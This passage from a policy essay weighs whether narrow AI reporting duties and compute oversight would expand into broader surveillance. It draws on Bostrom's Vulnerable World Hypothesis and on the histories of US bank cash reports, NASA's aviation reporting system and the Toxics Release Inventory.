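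None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer could file a report with the Commerce Department under a federal promise of confidentiality and still face a California subpoena for the same records. CIRCIA avoids part of this problem by barring both federal and state regulators from using a protected report against the company that filed it. Any federal safe harbor for AI incidents would need to do the same, or companies would write their federal reports to protect themselves from state attorneys general.

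## Do narrow duties stay narrow?

A legislature or an agency can change the limits on a reporting duty. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI asked California to cover more kinds of incident, Governor Newsom recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, and State Senator Becker introduced a bill that would require monthly reports on compute. Each of these changes might be sensible, but anyone deciding whether to support a narrow duty also has to consider how it could expand.

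### Can oversight stop at the data centre?

Defenders of compute oversight think a government can monitor frontier training without monitoring people, because the chips it requires are concentrated in a few large data centres. Heim and colleagues add that a government can deny someone access to chips, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms.

Some defenders also point out that governments already enforce bans on dangerous goods without becoming surveillance states. Officials who suspect that a data centre is hiding an illegal training run can ask a judge for a warrant, and they will usually have time to get one because such runs last for weeks. The monitoring system could even report nothing until enough chips were working together to break a limit. Such rules would not affect people's laptops, just as the rules for chemical plants do not affect their kitchens.

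Critics reply that the techniques meant to protect privacy are mostly research proposals. Shavit's design for chips that record their own work depended on solving technical problems that were still open when he proposed it. Critics also expect developers to get better at splitting large training runs among many small sites. Watching a few data centres would then no longer work, and critics think governments would respond with more invasive monitoring. Even if one method revealed only the size of a training run, officials might prefer one that revealed more.

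Some of these critics worry about power even more than privacy. If people come to need advanced AI for most important work, a government that decides which models may exist will control something everyone depends on. It could block models it merely dislikes, using equipment installed to stop dangerous ones.

Heim and colleagues favour compute oversight but warn that it could leak private data, tempt officials to abuse their power and entrench authoritarian regimes. They write that "some things are better ungoverned". They want the law to exempt small-scale computing and to limit which companies regulators can question and what they can ask. They also recommend public consultation on new rules, appeals to the courts, internal inspectors and public reports on what the regulator does.

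How long oversight can stay limited to large data centres depends partly on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is more capable than everyone else's, the models to watch will probably remain the expensive ones. Heim and colleagues expect a few developers to build the most capable models for as long as extra compute keeps improving performance.

But suppose any model as capable as today's 10^26-operation models is dangerous, however much better the leading models become. A home computer with a good graphics chip might manage 4 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, it would drop from 10^26 operations to that level in ten to eleven years. This estimate is rough because the trend may not last, a home computer may not have enough memory, and faster chips would bring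 the date forward. Better defences could also make the capability less dangerous by then.

Some specialised models already need little compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations and predicted the shapes of proteins better than people could. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model trained with that little compute would also cover many harmless ones.

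### Bostrom's black ball

Most defenders of compute oversight want to avoid general surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether people might one day need it. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't uninvent a technology.

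Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. A government could ban the research, but students would work out the secret. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In what he calls the optimistic version of the story, many cities are destroyed anyway, and the survivors live with paid informants, frequent police raids and continuous digital monitoring.

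The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably detect and stop every individual or small group that plans something nearly everyone opposes
- there is no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict
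- people and states have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

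Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* concludes that the considerations it discusses give a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

Bostrom also supports narrower measures where a danger has a bottleneck. For example, only a few closely monitored companies could be allowed to own machines that make DNA, and they would make it for customers. This resembles the proposals for cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips. His case for watching everyone applies to dangers without such a bottleneck, and AI could become one of them if training a dangerous model became cheap enough.

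The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first objection has limited force, because if only one person in ten million would use an easily made nuclear bomb, there would still be about 800 of them. The second is stronger, since slowing one dangerous technology could be far less intrusive than watching everyone who might misuse it. But enforcing a slowdown also requires monitoring, as the MIRI draft agreement shows.

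Other critics fear that a surveillance system could lead to totalitarian rule or radicalise some of the people it watched. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule this out, so anyone who uses it to justify surveillance has to compare these dangers with the one surveillance is meant to prevent. Bostrom and the privacy critics both think that cheap, widely available means of mass destruction would create strong pressure for general surveillance, but they disagree about how far to resist it.

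### What happened to cash reports

The privacy critics predict that when people evade a narrow rule, governments widen it. The Bank Secrecy Act, whose cash-reporting requirement the Supreme Court upheld in *Shultz*, is a good test of this prediction because it began with a simple threshold and officials have counted the reports.

In 1972 the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It has never adjusted that figure for inflation, so the duty has expanded to cover transactions of lower real value without anyone having to propose or vote for the change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. If the Treasury had kept up with inflation, there would have been at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year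 since 2014.

Officials also widened the duty deliberately. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up related cash transactions over a day, to catch customers who split their deposits. As a result, some banks record who is making deposits as small as $500, because more deposits could take the day's total past $10,000. Likewise, the proposal to label cloud jobs a hundred times smaller than the threshold is meant to catch divided training runs.

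In 1992 Congress added the legal basis for suspicious activity reports, which the Cato Institute calls perhaps the most consequential change to the Bank Secrecy Act. A cash report only requires a bank to count money, but a suspicious activity report requires it to judge whether a customer may be committing a crime, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more. Splitting deposits to avoid a cash report is one reason for suspicion, and financial institutions have reported more than 900,000 cases of it a year.

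Laws and regulations also extended the duty to more kinds of business, including casinos and money transfer companies. The cash form grew to 57 fields, some of them optional, such as the customer's gender and occupation. However, examiners expect a bank to fill in what it knows, and 77% of recent forms included gender. GAO estimates that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use that information.

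By April 1993, banks and other businesses had filed nearly 50 million cash reports, according to testimony summarised in GAO's *Money Laundering*. The volume was already making analysis difficult and expensive. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that now runs the system, received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

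### Who uses the reports

Of the 167 million cash reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's main portal by the end of that period. The share they used could be higher, because some agencies search their own copies and investigators can read a summary without opening the report. It could also be lower, because downloading thousands of reports at once counts as opening all of them.

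In GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, to which 60% responded, an estimated 91% considered cash reports important to their work. But an estimated 64% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead with similar efficiency.

The IRS defends the low threshold. Its criminal investigation division (2026) found that the median amounts of the cash reports in its investigations were $12,000 to $12,543, so investigators would lose many reports they now use if the threshold were higher. These medians don't show that small transactions are especially suspicious, because most cash reports are for small amounts anyway. An earlier GAO study found that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut banks' cash reports by 65% in 2018.

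The division says 11.7% of the investigations it opened in 2025 began with a filing under the Act. FinCEN reports that 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. So about one in ten of all the investigations the division opened began with a suspicious activity report and about one in a hundred with a cash report, although there were more than four times as many cash reports.

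This comparison is a problem for people who want reporting duties to have simple, objective triggers. The duty to report suspicions is more intrusive than the $10,000 threshold, but it has produced many more of the tax service's cases from far fewer reports. A compute threshold resembles the $10,000 threshold because a company can apply it without judging anyone. A government that wanted better leads from cloud companies would therefore have reason to ask for their suspicions about customers as well as billing records.

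Agencies also search the cash reports during investigations. In 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could use FinCEN's search tool. Officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times, and federal partners with integrated access made 96% of those searches. These partners can download the data to their own systems, where FinCEN doesn't track its use, although the agencies must keep logs. GAO estimates that 47% of agencies search cash reports as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution. Most of these reports describe lawful transactions, but officials can still find them when they look into the people named.

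### Why the system is hard to shrink

In 1994, Congress tried to reduce the number of cash reports by requiring the Treasury to exempt some routine transactions. But representatives of large banks told GAO that they rarely use the exemptions, because claiming them takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. An AI law that let companies skip reports of harmless near misses could have the same problem if companies had to document why each one was harmless.

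Congress tried again with a law that took effect in January 2021 and required the Treasury to review the thresholds and report within about a year. As of July 2024, more than two years after the deadline, the Treasury still hadn't done so. A duty to review a threshold achieves little if the agency faces no consequences for ignoring it.

Support for change has grown. A bill introduced in October 2025 would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and require inflation adjustments every five years (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was working on higher thresholds and might consider how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) would prefer to abolish the reports and make investigators get warrants, but otherwise would raise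 the cash threshold to at least $80,000.

Regulators also dropped an expansion in November 2026, when FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to make banks keep records on some cross-border transfers above $250 instead of $3,000 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). The proposal had been pending for six years and would also have applied to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

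The history therefore supports much of the critics' prediction, but not the idea that growth is unstoppable. Evasion led officials to collect information about transactions below the threshold, and they also added a duty to report suspicious transactions. But the biggest increase in the number of cash reports may have come from leaving the threshold unchanged for fifty years.

### Systems that grew without watching more people

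NASA's reporting system for pilots has grown too. It received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000, and it takes reports from cabin crew and mechanics as well as pilots. But it hasn't become a tool for punishing the people who use it. The rule against using the reports in enforcement helps, and so does removing names, because a future head of the Federal Aviation Administration who wanted to punish pilots wouldn't find their names in old reports.

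The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer comparison for AI because companies have to file reports. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial sites with at least ten employees that handle more than a set weight of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the data.

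This duty has expanded repeatedly. The agency nearly doubled the list of chemicals in 1994, added industries such as mining and electricity generation in 1997, and later lowered the reporting thresholds for some chemicals that build up in the body, such as mercury. But only about 21,000 sites file each year, compared with roughly 335,000 businesses and other filers under the Bank Secrecy Act. The reports still cover the chemicals a site releases and don't track its customers' activities.

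| | Bank cash reports | NASA's aviation reports | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the report describes | A customer | Usually the reporter's own mistake or a hazard | The company's own site |
| Threshold | $10,000 a day, never adjusted | None | Weight of each chemical handled in a year |
| Who can identify the subject later | Hundreds of agencies | Almost nobody, once NASA removes the names | Everyone |
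| What grew | Filers, facts required, reports and searches | Reports and kinds of reporter | Chemicals and industries |

The inventory shows that a duty can expand without coming much closer to surveillance of individuals. It also shows that secrecy isn't always necessary. Anyone can use the data for any purpose, but a factory's emissions reveal little about anybody's private life. A public list of AI companies' compute totals might work similarly, although companies would object that it helped competitors.

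These three cases are too few to show how likely an AI duty is to grow, and other systems might give a different picture. They also can't separate the effects of legal design from those of politics. Fear of drug trafficking and terrorism helped expand bank reporting, while pilots could refuse to use a voluntary system they didn't trust. The number of reports doesn't measure harm, since a report that nobody reads may do its subject no harm.

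AI differs from all three because researchers find methods that make capable models easier to train, which has no parallel in large cash deposits. That gives governments a technical reason to widen an AI duty even if nobody evades it. But there are only a few frontier developers, so they can lobby together against expansion far more easily than millions of bank customers can.

### What current AI laws would let grow

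Whether a company reports on itself or on its customers seems to matter more than the exact threshold. California's frontier developers report on their own models, much as factories report on their own emissions. Cloud companies would report on their customers, as banks do, and a government could keep adding questions about those customers. A legislature that wanted to limit the growth of reporting duties could set stricter limits for cloud companies than for developers.

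Inflation will slowly lower the real value of one of California's thresholds, the $500 million revenue test for large developers. If prices rose as much as they did between 1972 and 2023, $500 million would be worth only about $69 million in today's money.

Congress could link a dollar threshold to inflation, but there is no obvious equivalent for compute. If the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to about 2.9 × 10^26 after three years to keep covering only runs that cost as much as a 10^26 run does today. But if matching the capabilities of today's 10^26 models took about 27 times less compute by then, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering models that capable. These figures are nearly 80 times apart, so a legislature has to decide whether to keep the number of covered companies small or keep covering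 the same capabilities.

A threshold fixed at 10^26 does neither. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but if legislators ignore its advice, the old number will stay in force, much as the cash threshold did.

The EU gives the Commission more freedom to change its threshold, although the European Parliament or the Council can block a change. The Commission's power lasts five years at a time but renews automatically unless either body objects. A true sunset clause would instead end the power unless legislators voted to keep it. New York's law leaves more room for an agency to expand the duties, because its new office can make rules.

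Sunset clauses force legislators to reconsider a law. The government once collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a power to demand business records, which Congress let expire in 2020. But when Congress extends a law only briefly, as it did with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, companies can't plan around legal protections that might disappear in a few weeks.

The rules on who receives a report matter as much as the threshold. FinCEN's experience suggests that control over reports weakens once other agencies have their own copies. SB 53's loose sharing rules carry the same risk. The EU's deletion rule is a better safeguard, if authorities follow it.

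New proposals would widen what companies must disclose. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The plan would give the federal government a closer look at that work, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Such a duty could stay limited to a few developers and reveal nothing about users. But companies use AI in research continuously, so they would need to update their disclosures regularly. Many software companies also use AI to write code, and some modify models, so the definition of "developing" a model would determine whether the duty covered ten companies or thousands.

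So far, opponents have narrowed or stopped AI duties about as often as supporters have extended them. New York weakened its bill before the law took effect, President Trump revoked the federal order on training runs, and the Commerce Department never finished its rules for cloud companies. This doesn't show that the surviving duties will stay narrow, because most are too new to have expanded.

A legislature could make a duty's growth harder to overlook by requiring the authority to publish how many reports it received and what share it opened. It could also let unused duties expire unless legislators renewed them. Finally, it could cap the number of companies that must file, so that the threshold rose automatically if cheaper chips brought in too many. The cap would keep the duty small, but the duty would then miss some capable models.

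These measures would help most against slow growth like that of cash reports, and much less after a disaster. Congress expanded banks' duties to check customers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If an AI system killed thousands of people, legislators could remove a filing limit or a sunset clause just as quickly.
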